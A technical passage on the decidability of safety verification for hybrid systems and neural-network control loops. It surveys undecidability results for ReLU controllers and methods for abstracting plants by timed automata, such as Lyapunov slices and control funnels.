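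The counter is zero if c = 1 at the start of a round. A second clock holds the other counter. To add 1, the automaton guesses a value for another clock, doubles it in the same way and checks that the result equals c. If the guess was wrong, the run gets stuck before reaching the halting location.

A variable with one constant rate can't break the initialisation rule, but it can still lead to undecidability if guards can compare it with other variables. Suppose one variable always runs at rate 2. We can imitate a variable that switches between rates 1 and 2 by using an ordinary clock while the rate should be 1 and the faster variable while it should be 2, copying the value across at each switch. The automaton can copy a value by resetting one variable at a guessed moment and later testing whether the two are equal. Henzinger and colleagues therefore obtain undecidability for every constant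 rate other than 1. Comparisons between ordinary clocks preserve decidability because the difference between the clocks stays constant as time passes.

### A sampled car

The car's position breaks the initialisation rule even in a very simple model. Suppose the controller sets the speed directly, choosing 28, 30 or 32 m/s every 0.1 s. Each new speed changes the rate of the position without resetting the position itself. These changes happen at fixed times, wherever the car is, whereas the gate changes rate only when it reaches a fixed position.

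However, fixed sampling times can still give finitely many classes. In *Discrete-time control for rectangular hybrid automata* (Henzinger and Kopke, 1999), the controller can act only at whole-number times. Rectangular automata then have finite bisimulations even if the variables' rates change between locations without the variables being assigned new values. Henzinger adds the condition that the variables stay within bounds or never decrease.

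At its three speeds, the car moves 2.8, 3.0 or 3.2 m in 0.1 s, and all three distances are multiples of 0.2 m. If we mark the road every 0.2 m, two cars that start in the same gap between marks and receive the same commands will be in the same gap as each other at every later sample. A 100 m stretch of road has 501 marks and 500 gaps, which makes 1,001 classes, provided that the guards also use multiples of 0.2 m. The stopwatch program no longer works, because it has to reset clocks at times such as 1⅞ and, for larger counters, at ever finer fractions.

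This result holds only if the sampling period is fixed. If a command takes effect as soon as the network finishes calculating, and the calculation time varies, the rate can change at any real-valued time and the guarantee no longer holds. The benchmark car has a fixed period, so the initialisation rule alone doesn't prevent it from having finitely many classes.

The main obstacle is that the car's variables depend on one another. The controller sets an acceleration, and the position changes at a rate equal to the speed, which is itself a variable. A rectangular automaton can't express this relationship because it restricts each rate to a fixed interval in each location.

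For example, suppose the gap is 1 m above some fixed limit and shrinks at a constant 10/k m/s, where k is a whole number. It loses 1/k metres per sample and reaches the limit after k samples. A state with k = 2 is therefore not equivalent to one with k = 3, because only the first reaches the limit in two steps. Each k gives a different class, so there are infinitely many, even though sampling is regular and the gap shrinks at a constant rate. This alone doesn't make reachability undecidable, but Premises 1 and 2 require a finite set of classes, which no longer exists.

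Even weak dependence between rates can cause undecidability when jumps can happen at any time. Henzinger and colleagues proved this for clocks with three additional variables whose rates lie between 1 and 2, where the first never rises faster than the second, nor the second faster than the third. The rates never change from one location to another, so the only new feature is this ordering.

### Curved motion with forgetful jumps

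*O-Minimal Hybrid Systems* (Lafferriere, Pappas and Sastry, 2000) identifies a large family of systems that always have finite bisimulations, and so finitely many classes, even though their motion can be much richer than straight lines.

In mathematical logic, a collection of functions and sets is o-minimal if every subset of the real line that we can define with them consists of finitely many points and intervals. Polynomials and the exponential function have this property, so the thermostat's cooling curve is allowed. The sine function over all real numbers lacks it because it is zero at infinitely many separate points, so a pendulum that swings forever without friction is excluded.

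O-minimality keeps the motion within each location simple enough to divide into finitely many classes. A curve can't enter and leave a guard's set infinitely often, and there are only finitely many orders in which it can pass through the relevant sets.

The restriction on jumps is much more severe. At every jump, each continuous variable must take a new value from a set that doesn't depend on the old one. The motion in one location can therefore affect how the motion in the next begins only through which edge the automaton takes. Brihaye and Michaux (2005) explain that this separates the discrete and continuous parts, so it is enough to find a finite set of classes for the motion in each location by itself.

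In the cruise-control loop, every evaluation of the network is a jump, so an o-minimal model would have to pick a new position and speed for the car ten times a second, independently of the old ones. The model would include a crash if the permitted positions covered the whole road, and it would assume the safety we want to prove if they covered only safe positions.

*Verification of Bounded Discrete Horizon Hybrid Automata* proves that automata with o-minimal motion and guards have a finite bisimulation even without the condition on jumps, provided the number of jumps is bounded. The car's motion during one control period is o-minimal, because solutions of polynomial differential equations are o-minimal over a bounded range and time. If a switch replaces the network, 5 s of cruise control therefore has finitely many classes in principle.

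But the proof that finitely many classes exist doesn't always provide a way to compute them. That requires an algorithm that can decide every statement in the underlying theory. Such an algorithm exists for polynomials, for example. There could also be too many classes for verification to be practical. If each of 50 control steps doubled the number of classes, there would be about 10¹⁵ times as many as at the start. And because the number of jumps is bounded, the guarantee doesn't cover trips of arbitrary length.

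### Noise, tolerances and time limits

Undecidability only means that no algorithm works for every system in a class. A particular car may be easy to verify, and tools often succeed without any guarantee that they will terminate. In Henzinger's railway crossing, for example, the gate can reverse halfway and the controller's reaction time is an unknown constant, so the model is outside the decidable classes. HyTech nevertheless found that the crossing is safe exactly when the reaction time is below 9.8 s. A hand calculation gives the same bound, because the fastest train takes 19.8 s to come within 10 m of the gate and the gate takes 10 s to close.

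The proofs rely on exact values, but no real stopwatch could store 1/2¹⁰⁰, because the slightest noise would destroy it. Some researchers therefore expected reachability to become decidable in a model where sufficiently similar runs can't be distinguished.

Henzinger and Raskin, in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, showed that reachability for rectangular automata remains undecidable even if all intervals in the model exclude their endpoints. They store a counter as a delay that can lie anywhere in an open interval, initially between 1/2 and 1. To add 1, the automaton requires the next delay to lie strictly between half the old lower limit and half the old upper limit. Any run sufficiently similar to a correct one therefore performs the same calculation.

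The room for error can differ between runs, though, and it shrinks as the counters grow. Rounding to a fixed precision is a stronger assumption, and Henzinger and Raskin point out that it makes the problem decidable in many cases.

Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, also define robustness without a fixed size of error, calling a property robust if it remains true under all sufficiently small changes. "The gap is greater than zero" is robust, but "the gap is at least zero" is not, since an arbitrarily small change can make it false when the gap is exactly zero. They prove that every true robust reachability property has a formal proof. This is consistent with the undecidability result, because the search for a proof that a state can be reached may go on forever if the state can't be reached. The search may therefore never end when a system is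 safe, which is the case we hope for in safety verification.

A fixed tolerance δ and a bounded time make it possible to design algorithms that always terminate. For polynomial differential equations, such as those of the car under a constant command, one such algorithm either proves the system safe or correctly reports that it isn't safe under disturbances of size δ. Similar algorithms handle many nonlinear systems with jumps.

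Close to the limit, either answer can be correct. If the smallest gap in any run is 1 cm more than required and the tolerance corresponds to 10 cm, the algorithm may prove safety or report a possible violation. An engineer would probably want to change the controller in either case, so this loss of exactness is often acceptable. These algorithms solve formulas about real numbers and don't divide the states into a finite set of classes.

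## What a neural controller does to finiteness

Some simple plants have finitely many classes when the controller picks each command from a short list. A neural network's command varies continuously with the state, which can produce infinitely many classes even when the plant has one variable and sampling is perfectly regular.

### Two neurons and infinitely many classes

A made-up example shows how this happens. The plant's only variable x starts between 0 and 1 and obeys x′ = u. Once a second, a network with two neurons reads x and sets

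u = max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2)

The command stays constant for a second, so the next sample is x + u. For x up to 1/2, the second neuron is off and the next sample is 2x. For larger x, both neurons are on and the next sample is 2 − 2x. Mathematicians call this function the tent map because its graph rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0.

If a guard tests whether x is above 1/2, a bisimulation must separate the states below 1/2 from those above it. We can try to build one by cutting a cell wherever its states lead to different cells. The cut at 1/2 forces cuts at 1/4 and 3/4, because both states lead to 1/2. Those cuts force new ones at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ cells, and the process never stops.

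No other partition would do better. If two different states are on the same side of 1/2, they are twice as far apart one second later. States on the same side are at most 1/2 apart, so the distance can't keep doubling, and the two eventually end up on opposite sides. For example, 0.30 and 0.31 lead to 0.80 and 0.16 after six seconds. Therefore no two states are equivalent, and every state is a class of its own. Since a timed automaton has only finitely many clock regions, no timed automaton is bisimilar to this loop.

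It is still easy to prove that x never leaves the interval from 0 to 1. If x is between 0 and 1/2, then 2x is between 0 and 1, and if x is between 1/2 and 1, then 2 − 2x is too. Between samples, x moves in a straight line, so it stays in the interval. The interval is therefore an inductive invariant, and k-induction would succeed with k = 1.

A finite bisimulation guarantees that a search through the classes ends with the right answer, whichever classes we declare bad. A safety proof only needs an inductive invariant, which can exist even when there is no finite bisimulation.

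Even exact reachability can remain decidable. If x starts at a fraction p/q, every later sample is a multiple of 1/q. There are only q + 1 such values, so the run eventually repeats. For example, if x starts at 0.4, it alternates between 0.4 and 0.8.

### A network that runs programs

For neural controllers in general, however, reachability is undecidable. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved this for ReLU networks with a trivial plant, whose new state is just the network's latest command. The problem remains undecidable even for networks with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and integer weights, starting from a single initial state.

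Like the proof for stopwatches, this one uses two-counter machines. The three plant variables hold a program's current line number p and its two counters c and d. The network reads these values and outputs what they will be after the next instruction. The plant feeds the new values back to the network, so the loop executes one instruction per control step.

Schilling and Zimmermann assemble the network from small groups of neurons, which they call gadgets. For every line ℓ, one gadget tests whether the program is at that line:

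y = max(0, p − ℓ + 1),  a = max(0, y − 2·max(0, y − 1))

For whole numbers p, the result a is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 otherwise. If p = ℓ + 2, for example, y is 3 and a is max(0, 3 − 4) = 0. A second gadget uses a to carry out the line's instruction. For instructions on counter c, these gadgets compute, in slightly simplified form:

| Instruction on line ℓ | New value of c | New line number |
| --- | --- | --- |
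| Add 1 to c | c + a | p + a |
| Subtract 1 from c, unless it is 0 | max(0, c − a) | p + a |
| Go to line m if c = 0 | c | p + a + (m − ℓ − 1)·max(0, a − c) |

If a = 0, each gadget returns its inputs unchanged. In the last row, max(0, a − c) is 1 only if the program is at line ℓ and the counter is zero, and the line number then becomes m.

All the gadgets run at once, so the network has to extract the result of the active one. Suppose the program has three instructions, c is 5, and the active gadget adds 1. The active gadget returns 6 and the other two return 5. The network adds these up and subtracts the old value of c twice, which leaves 6.

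If we call a state bad when p is the number of the program's stop line, the loop is unsafe exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that verified every such loop would solve the halting problem, and so would one that translated every such loop into a timed automaton with the same reachability answer. Premise 3, in its exact form, therefore fails for neural controllers as a class, no matter how simple the plant is.

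The problem also arises in networks with only one hidden layer. Schilling and Zimmermann put all the original layers side by side in a single wide one, so that each control step does the work of one original layer. Each instruction then takes seven steps, and a 1 that moves through seven additional variables marks when the instruction is complete.

Feedback gives the network this power. On its own, a ReLU network computes for a fixed number of layers and stops, but in a loop it can keep computing indefinitely. Schilling and Zimmermann note that researchers have proved similar results since the early 1990s for recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back to themselves.

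### Bounded states

The counters in this proof can grow without limit, unlike a car's speed, but a system with bounded variables can also run a program. *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable* (Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, 2001) studies systems that clip every variable to the range from −1 to 1, and shows that two such variables can store the entire tape of a Turing machine.

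If the tape symbols are 0 and 1, the encoding writes them as the digits 0 and 2 of a base-4 number. The symbols 1, 0, 1 become 0.202 in base 4, which is 2/4 + 0/16 + 2/64 = 0.53125. The number is at most 1/4 if the first symbol is 0 and at least 1/2 if it is 1. A continuous function can change from one rule to another in the gap between these ranges.

One variable stores the machine's internal state and the tape to the right of its head, and the other stores the tape to the left. Multiplying a variable by 4 and subtracting the first digit removes the first symbol. Adding a new digit and dividing by 4 puts a symbol in front.

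A ReLU network can do the same, because it can clip a number with two neurons. Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, gives the formula:

clip(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 1) − 1

So reachability is still undecidable for a ReLU controller whose plant has two variables that never leave a square.

Korda used the formula to prove that no algorithm can decide whether a linear plant with a ReLU controller always settles at zero. In the same work, Korda describes a method that searches for a stability proof built from polynomials. It succeeded on examples with up to 50 plant variables and several hundred neurons. Because the stability question is undecidable, we can't always compute in advance how large the polynomials need to be.

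This difficulty also arises with other controllers. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) proves a similar result for model predictive control, a standard method that chooses each command by optimising over a short prediction of the future.

### Loops with one plant variable

With one plant variable, what is known about reachability depends on the function that gives the next sample. Koiran and Moore simulated Turing machines with smooth functions of one variable, as *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) recounts. For piecewise-linear functions, such as the tent map, nobody knows whether reachability is decidable.

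Boker, Henzinger and Otop (2025) show why this is hard in *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem*. They ask whether a given fraction can be written as a finite or infinite sum of distinct powers of another fraction. They have an algorithm for powers of 1/2 or 1/3, but only partial results for powers of 2/5.

We can turn the case of 2/5 into a safety question about a controller with three neurons. The plant again obeys x′ = u with one sample per second, and x starts between 0 and 2/3. The network computes

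u = (3/2)·max(0, x) − (15/2)·max(0, x − 4/15) + (15/2)·max(0, x − 2/5)

A sample x is bad if it lies strictly between 4/15 and 2/5. Otherwise, the next sample is 5x/2 if x is at most 4/15, and 5x/2 − 1 if x is at least 2/5. Each step determines whether the next power of 2/5 belongs to the sum. If the sample is bad, neither including nor excluding that power works.

From 10/21, the samples alternate between 4/21 and 10/21, so this start is safe. From 1/2, the eleventh sample is about 0.315, which is bad. From any starting fraction, we can simulate the loop and wait for a bad sample or a repetition. But a run might never produce either, and no general method is known for recognising such a run. An algorithm that could verify every loop with one plant variable and a ReLU controller would have to handle this loop.

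Such an algorithm could not be fast in every case unless P = NP. Tveretina (2024), in *On the Complexity of Reachability and Mortality for Bounded Piecewise Affine Maps*, proved that reachability is co-NP-hard even when all the pieces are bounded, so it is at least as hard as checking that a propositional formula is true for all values of its variables.

The one-variable question appears to be still open. In February, *Non-Definability of Reachability in Büchi Arithmetic* (2026) placed one-dimensional maps of this kind at the boundary of decidability. In November, *Mortality Is Undecidable for $2 \times 2$ Integer Matrices* (2026) settled a related problem. It proves that no algorithm can decide whether some product of given 2 × 2 matrices is zero, even if there are always exactly 5,799 matrices. The 3 × 3 case was settled in 1970. The 2 × 2 result concerns plants with two variables and a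 free choice of linear rule at every step, so it does not answer the one-variable question.

### Rounding and noise

Even if a real loop is finite because computers store numbers with finitely many digits, it can have far too many states to list. If each of the cruise-control car's six plant variables had 32 bits, there would be 2¹⁹² states, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

Rounding affects only the network's numbers, so the car's position still varies continuously. A network with rounded outputs chooses from a finite, though very long, list of commands, but the car can have infinitely many equivalence classes of states even under a constant command.

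Rounding the plant as well can change what the loop does. Suppose we store x in the tent-map example with 53 binary places. Each step removes one place, so every run reaches zero within 54 seconds and stays there. With exact arithmetic, the run from 0.4 never reaches zero. A proof that every run of the rounded model settles at zero would therefore not hold for the exact one.

Assuming that small disturbances don't matter is more promising. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, considers systems in which every step may be off by some small amount ε. A system is robust if every state that is reachable for all positive ε is also reachable without disturbance.

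Reachability is decidable for robust systems because an algorithm can run two searches in parallel, exactly one of which must succeed. One looks for an exact run to the target, and the other for an ε at which the target is out of reach. Polynomial memory is enough if this ε needs only polynomially many binary digits, the state space is a bounded box, and the step function is sufficiently well behaved. Blanc proves that problems of this kind can also be PSPACE-hard, so they are about as hard as reachability in timed automata.

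The tent-map loop is not robust. An undisturbed run from 0.4 never falls below 0.4, but with disturbances of any size, the deviation can double every second until x can be almost anywhere in the interval.

A small change to the weights makes safety robust:

u = 0.9·max(0, x) − 3.8·max(0, x − 1/2)

The next sample is now 1.9x or 1.9 − 1.9x. If x starts between 0.037 and 0.97, every later sample lies in the same range, even if each step is off by up to 0.02. But the distance between two states on the same side of 1/2 still grows by a factor of 1.9 per second, so every state is in its own equivalence class. The loop therefore has a safety proof with a margin for error, even though it has no finite bisimulation that respects the threshold.

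### A limited number of steps

Reachability becomes decidable for ReLU networks with piecewise-linear plants when the number of control steps is fixed. Inputs that produce the same activation pattern (which neurons are on and which are off) form a polyhedron, a set with flat faces, and the network is affine on that set. One control step therefore turns a polyhedron of states into finitely many polyhedra, and an algorithm can check whether any of them contains a bad state.

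Schilling and Zimmermann prove a more general version with automata that read infinite strings of binary digits. The automaton reads the digits of a network's inputs and outputs side by side and accepts if the outputs are correct. It needs only finite memory to add numbers and multiply them by fixed fractions, much as a person doing written arithmetic only has to remember what to carry.

If another automaton describes the plant, an algorithm can combine the two into one automaton for k control steps and check whether it accepts any run from an initial state to a bad one. The algorithm tries k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and finds a violation if there is one. If the loop is safe, the algorithm never stops, so reachability is only semi-decidable.

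The method covers plants that switch between several linear rules at sampling instants, which is enough for some simple models of cruise control but not for the benchmark car, whose air drag depends on the square of its speed.

The computation required can be enormous because the number of activation patterns grows quickly. In the tent-map network, four patterns are conceivable, but only three can occur because the second neuron is never on when the first is off. For inputs between 0 and 1, only two occur. Even so, each step doubles the number of combinations, to 1,024 after 10 steps and about 10¹⁵ after 50.

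The cruise-control network cannot produce most of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) conceivable patterns. It has five inputs, and 20 flat cuts divide a five-dimensional space into at most 21,700 pieces. Its five layers of 20 neurons can therefore produce at most 21,700⁵ patterns, or about 5 × 10²¹. This bound covers one evaluation of the network, and the benchmark has 50. Branch-and-bound tools are useful because they can discard many patterns at once without listing them.

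### Sigmoid and tanh networks

Many networks use smooth functions such as tanh or the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) instead of the ReLU. Both contain the exponential function, so polynomial equations and inequalities can't describe them exactly, as Korda points out.

For these networks, it isn't known whether even a single control step is decidable in general. Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from polynomial equations and inequalities with logical connectives. He also asked whether such an algorithm exists when the statements can contain the exponential function. In September 2026, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* still described a positive answer as a conjecture.

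Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Roughly, the conjecture is that exponentials satisfy no polynomial equations except those that follow from known rules such as eᵃ⁺ᵇ = eᵃeᵇ. In *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) derive the same result from a simple list of axioms, also assuming the conjecture.

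The real field with the exponential function is o-minimal, so a loop with a sigmoid network and a polynomial sampled plant has finitely many classes over any fixed number of steps. But we don't have a proven general method for computing them.

This matters less in practice, because only cases in which two quantities might be exactly equal require the missing algorithm. A few digits are enough to prove that tanh(0.5), which is about 0.462, is less than 0.47. Verification tools work with upper and lower bounds, and a controller whose safety depended on exact equality would be a poor design.

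### Learned plant models

Engineers often lack accurate equations for the plant. They can instead train a second network on recorded data to predict the plant's next state from its current state and the controller's command. The closed loop then consists of two networks.

The plant model alone can make verification undecidable. Even if the controller always outputs zero, the plant model can contain the gadgets that run a two-counter program, and the loop then reaches a bad state exactly when the program halts. Replacing the neural controller with a simpler one therefore does not guarantee decidability if the plant model is a ReLU network.

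A ReLU plant model is piecewise linear, so its reachability over a fixed number of steps is decidable even if the real plant has air drag. However, the model's neurons add to the computation. If the controller and the plant model each have 100 neurons, a single control step has up to 2²⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns.

A proof about the learned model also has to allow for its prediction errors. If each prediction is off by at most e, we can over-approximate the real plant by letting the next state be anything within e of the predicted one. The modified tent-map loop would still be safe with e = 0.02, but the original would be unsafe with any positive e, because it goes from 1/2 to exactly 1 and any overshoot takes it out of the interval.

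The bound e must hold for every state and command that can occur in the loop. A small error on recorded data doesn't establish this, especially if the controller takes the plant into states the data doesn't cover.

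## Replacing the loop by a timed automaton that contains its behaviours

In general, no timed automaton reproduces a neural control loop exactly, so the argument uses the weaker form of Premise 3, which requires only that the automaton contain the loop's behaviours. Premise 4 also requires the automaton to be small and precise enough to be useful.

### From speeds to clock guards

The basic construction divides the plant's state space into cells and turns each cell into a location. A clock measures the time since the plant entered the cell, and bounds on the plant's speed there limit how long it can stay.

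Suppose a car drives along 10 m of road at 2 to 4 m/s, and we divide the road into ten 1 m cells. The car takes 0.25 to 0.5 s to cross each cell. The location for each cell therefore has the invariant c ≤ 0.5, and the edge to the next location has the guard c ≥ 0.25 and resets the clock c. If we measure time in quarters of a second, the constants 0.25 and 0.5 become 1 and 2, so c has only six clock regions.

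The clock makes the model much more precise than cells alone. Without it, the model would only record, every 0.1 s, which cell the car might be in. The car moves 0.2 to 0.4 m between samples, so from any cell it could either stay or move to the next. The untimed model therefore allows the car to cross all ten cells in 1 s, or to stay in the first one forever. With the clock, the crossing takes between 2.5 and 5 s. *Neural transition system abstraction for neural network dynamical system models* describes an untimed method for learned models. It partitions the state space using data, computes which cells can follow which, and checks properties in a logic without clocks.

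### Why safety carries over

We can prove that the timed automaton contains every behaviour of the car by taking any real trip and recording when the car crosses each cell boundary. The automaton can reproduce the trip by waiting in each location for exactly as long as the car spends in the corresponding cell. The car spends at most 0.5 s in a cell, so the invariant holds, and at least 0.25 s, so the guard holds when the automaton has to leave the location. By induction over the crossings, the automaton can be in the matching location at every moment of the trip.

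We then mark a location as bad if its cell contains any bad state. If no bad location is reachable, the car is safe.

The lower limit on the time doesn't apply in the first cell, because a car that starts 10 cm before a boundary can cross it almost at once. Variables that can move in both directions cause a similar problem. A car's speed may rise into a cell and immediately fall out again, so the edge back can't have a positive lower limit. If the rate of change can also be zero, the speed may stay in the cell forever, so there is no upper limit either. The construction is still sound in such cells, but the clock no longer adds information.

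### Removing a spurious counterexample

Suppose the car must pass a barrier at the end of the road before it closes at 4 s. The car drives at a steady 3 m/s and gets there after 3.3 s. But the automaton allows it to spend 0.5 s in every cell and arrive after 5 s, so a checker reports a violation that never happens.

This counterexample exists because each cell covers all speeds from 2 to 4 m/s, and the automaton does not record that this car drives at 3 m/s. The automaton can even spend 0.25 s in one cell and 0.5 s in the next, as if the car had instantly halved its speed. Shorter cells don't help, because a hundred cells of 10 cm take 0.025 to 0.05 s each, which again adds up to 2.5 to 5 s.

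What helps is to divide the speeds into cells as well:

| Speed cells | Locations | Arrival times the automaton allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 2.5–5 s |
| 5 | 50 | 3.13–3.57 s |
| 21 | 210 | 3.28–3.39 s |

Five speed cells are enough for the proof when the barrier closes after 4 s. If it closed after 3.4 s, the car would still pass in time, but the proof would need about 21. The number of locations therefore depends on the safety margin as well as on the plant.

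A car that changes speed is harder to model. Suppose it speeds up from 2 to 4 m/s partway across a cell. The time it still needs depends on the distance it has already covered, which is twice the clock's value when the speed changes. A timed automaton can't calculate with this value, for the same reason that changing a variable's rate without resetting it breaks the initialisation rule. The guard must therefore allow for every possible position in the cell.

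### Growth with dimension

Dividing each variable's range into ten intervals gives 10⁶ cells for the six-variable cruise-control plant and 10¹² for the twelve-variable quadrotor in the 2026 competition.

Ten cells per variable is also coarse. Dividing speeds from 0 to 40 m/s into ten cells makes each cell 4 m/s wide. When both cars are in the same speed cell, the automaton allows the gap to close at up to 4 m/s, even if the real cars are driving at the same speed. The distance the car behind must keep varies by 5.6 m within one speed cell. Using 20 cells per variable would give 64 million cells for six variables and 4 × 10¹⁵ for twelve.

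Premise 4 may therefore hold for plants with two or three variables, but a uniform grid makes it implausible for the larger benchmarks.

### Slices that the plant crosses in one direction

Cells that follow the plant's motion can be much more efficient than a grid. *Abstraction of Dynamical Systems by Timed Automata* (Wisniewski and Sloth, 2011) builds them from Lyapunov functions, functions of the plant's state that decrease along every trajectory until the plant comes to rest. If φ is such a function, the plant can enter the set where φ ≤ 4 but can't leave it. The states with φ between 1 and 4 form a slice, which a trajectory can leave only on the inner side, where φ = 1.

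Each function has its own clock. If φ falls from a to b across a slice, the shortest and longest crossing times are

(a − b) / (fastest decrease of φ in the slice)  and  (a − b) / (slowest decrease of φ in the slice)

The automaton is sound if the guard uses the first of these times or a smaller one, and the invariant uses the second or a larger one. A run that starts inside a slice needs the same exception as a car that starts inside a cell. Calculating these time limits does not require solving the plant's differential equations.

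For example, let x′ = −x and φ = x², so φ decreases at the rate 2φ. In the slice from φ = 4 to φ = 1, this rate is between 2 and 8, so the crossing takes between 0.375 and 1.5 s. Cutting the slice at φ = 2 and φ = 3 narrows the range for the total crossing time to between 0.54 and 0.92 s. Finer cells help here because the rate depends on φ, whereas the car's speed on the road did not depend on its position.

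In this example, every trajectory takes ln 2 (about 0.69) seconds to cross the slice. If the guard and the invariant both use this time, the abstraction is complete, which means that the automaton reaches exactly the cells that the plant reaches at each moment. Wisniewski and Sloth show that a complete abstraction is possible whenever φ decreases at a rate proportional to φ. In practice there is still a small error, because clock constants must be rational and ln 2 is irrational. A complete abstraction can also cause a false alarm if only part of a cell is bad.

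One function rarely describes a plant well enough, so the method uses several and forms cells where their slices overlap. If every slice of each function overlaps every combination of slices of the others, the automaton is a product of small automata with one clock each. Six functions with ten slices each then need six automata with ten locations each, 60 in total, instead of one automaton with 10⁶. If one of the small automata is enough to prove safety, the checker can ignore the rest. But if a state is bad only because of a combination of slices, the checker needs the product, and the number of locations multiplies again.

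Wisniewski and Sloth tested the method on a linear system with three variables and three quadratic Lyapunov functions. All trajectories from a box of initial states had to avoid an unsafe box, reach a goal within 10 s and stay there. Using the timed automaton, they proved this and showed that every trajectory reaches the goal after 7.7 s.

The method assumes that the plant's state alone determines its motion, and that a small change in the state causes only a proportionally small change in the motion. A loop with a ReLU network that reacted continuously would normally satisfy both conditions. With a sampled network, the motion also depends on the command held since the last sample. Suppose x′ = u and the network sets u = −3x/2 once a second. From x = 1, the plant passes 0 after two thirds of a second and reaches −1/2 at the next sample. The magnitude of x halves from one sample to the next,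 so the loop settles at zero, but between the first two samples x² falls to 0 and then rises to 1/4. The plant therefore crosses the slices of x² in both directions, which the method doesn't allow.

Someone also has to find suitable Lyapunov functions. Li and colleagues explain how to check Lyapunov conditions for neural controllers with alpha-beta-CROWN, and how to train networks to make the check more likely to succeed. But a single Lyapunov function may already prove safety. If all initial states satisfy φ ≤ 4 and no bad state does, the set of states with φ ≤ 4 is an inductive invariant that proves safety without clocks. The timed automaton is more useful for deadlines, such as the 10 s in the example.

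*Timed Game Abstraction of Control Systems* (Sloth and Wisniewski, 2010) adapted the method to designing a controller that switches between finitely many control laws. Every law must make the plant cross the slice boundaries in a definite direction, inwards or outwards. The result is a timed game, in which the controller chooses some jumps and the environment chooses others. Existing tools could not solve these games because the jumps changed the clocks in ways the tools did not support.

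### Control funnels

Another approach tracks the system with a clock instead of dividing up its state space. Suppose a robot should move at 1 m/s, and its controller halves any position error every second. If the robot is within 0.8 m of its intended position now, it will stay within 0.8 m, and after 2 s it will be within 0.2 m. A clock that measures progress along the intended motion therefore also gives the robot's position, up to a known error.

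*Timed-Automata Abstraction of Switched Dynamical Systems Using Control Funnels* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2015) turns this idea into a timed automaton. A control funnel is a set that changes over time and that the plant can't leave while a particular control law is active. In the example, it extends 0.8 m on either side of the intended position. For linear plants in general, it is an ellipsoid that moves along a reference trajectory. Each location of the automaton represents one funnel, and the automaton needs only three clocks, however many variables the plant has. One clock measures progress along the reference trajectory, another the time since the last change of funnel, and the third the total time.

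The automaton can switch to another control law when the current funnel lies entirely inside one of that law's funnels. It then sets the first clock to the right point on the new trajectory. Reachability remains decidable because the clock is set to a constant. The automaton can also move to a smaller funnel for the same law once the error has had enough time to shrink. In the robot example, it can move from the 0.8 m funnel to the 0.2 m funnel after 2 s.

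In one experiment, a machine on a straight track had to collect packages that arrived in three lanes at times 40, 111 and 122, and take them to a fourth lane. It could carry two at once. The model used 12 reference trajectories with 48 funnels, and UPPAAL found a working schedule. The machine delivered the first package immediately because it would not have had time to do so between the other two pickups. It also went slightly past the second package's lane before picking it up, so that it could collect the third without accelerating too hard.

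However, these automata contain only some of the plant's behaviours. Every run of the automaton corresponds to a real motion, so a run that reaches the goal gives a schedule that works. But even if the automaton has no run to a bad state, the plant may still reach one in a way the automaton doesn't cover. Control funnels are therefore suitable for designing a controller, while verifying an existing neural controller requires an over-approximation.

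Timed-automata regions might still help if the network only chose between control laws with known funnels. We would have to prove that the network either keeps the current law or makes a switch that the automaton allows, in every state of a funnel and at every time when it can act. The automaton would then contain all behaviours of the loop. A network that sets an acceleration directly, like the one in the cruise-control benchmark, doesn't have this form.

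The method can also need many funnels. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2017), in *Timed-automata abstraction of switched dynamical systems using control invariants*, applied it to a simple car with three plant variables, two for position and one for direction. The automaton had 525 funnels and about 140,000 transitions. Because the car's motion is nonlinear, they estimated the funnels from simulations and did not prove that the car stays inside them, so the plan that the checker finds is correct only if the estimates are correct.

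### Adding the network

To include a neural controller in a cell-based automaton, we first bound the network's output over each cell, for example with alpha-beta-CROWN, and then bound how fast the plant's state can change under any output within those bounds. In the cruise-control benchmark, the acceleration follows a′ = 2(a_c − a), where a_c is the network's command. If a is between −0.5 and 0 m/s² in a cell and the network's commands there are between −3 and −1 m/s², the acceleration falls at between 1 and 6 m/s³ and takes between 0.08 and 0.5 s to cross the cell.

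These bounds have to cover the command currently being held, which the network may have computed when the car was in a different cell. If the network takes a whole control period to compute a command, the held command can be based on a reading up to two periods old. We can allow for this by bounding the network's output over all cells the car might have come from, but that widens the range of commands.

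A controller with a finite set of commands is easier to model because each location can record which command is being held. If the command in the example is known to be −2 m/s², the acceleration falls at 3 to 4 m/s³ and crosses the cell in 0.13 to 0.17 s. The longest time is then a third more than the shortest, instead of six times as long. Three possible commands triple the number of locations. If the command can take any value in a range, we have to divide that range into cells too, which amounts to adding a seventh variable to the plant. Each cell still covers many commands.

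*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* uses a finite set of commands in this way, though without timed automata. It tests a collision-avoidance system for drones in which five networks choose between flying straight and four rates of turn. The method stores pairs, each made up of a box of plant states and a command. Each box can lead to up to five commands at the next step. To stop the number of pairs from growing exponentially, the method merges nearby boxes that have the same command.

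Both aircraft started at fixed speeds, so only the other aircraft's direction of approach and heading varied. Even so, the analysis began with 198,764 boxes and took about 12 days on 24 processor cores. It proved the system safe for 90.3% of the initial states. If each aircraft's speed also varied and was divided into ten intervals, the analysis would begin with a hundred times as many boxes and, at the same rate, take more than three years.

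That method follows only the states that the system can reach from its starting positions. A timed automaton with a fixed grid would need cells for the whole area within sensor range. Even with fixed speeds, a grid at the resolution of the initial boxes (80 feet and 0.01 radians) would have about 20 million cells, or 100 million locations with the five commands.

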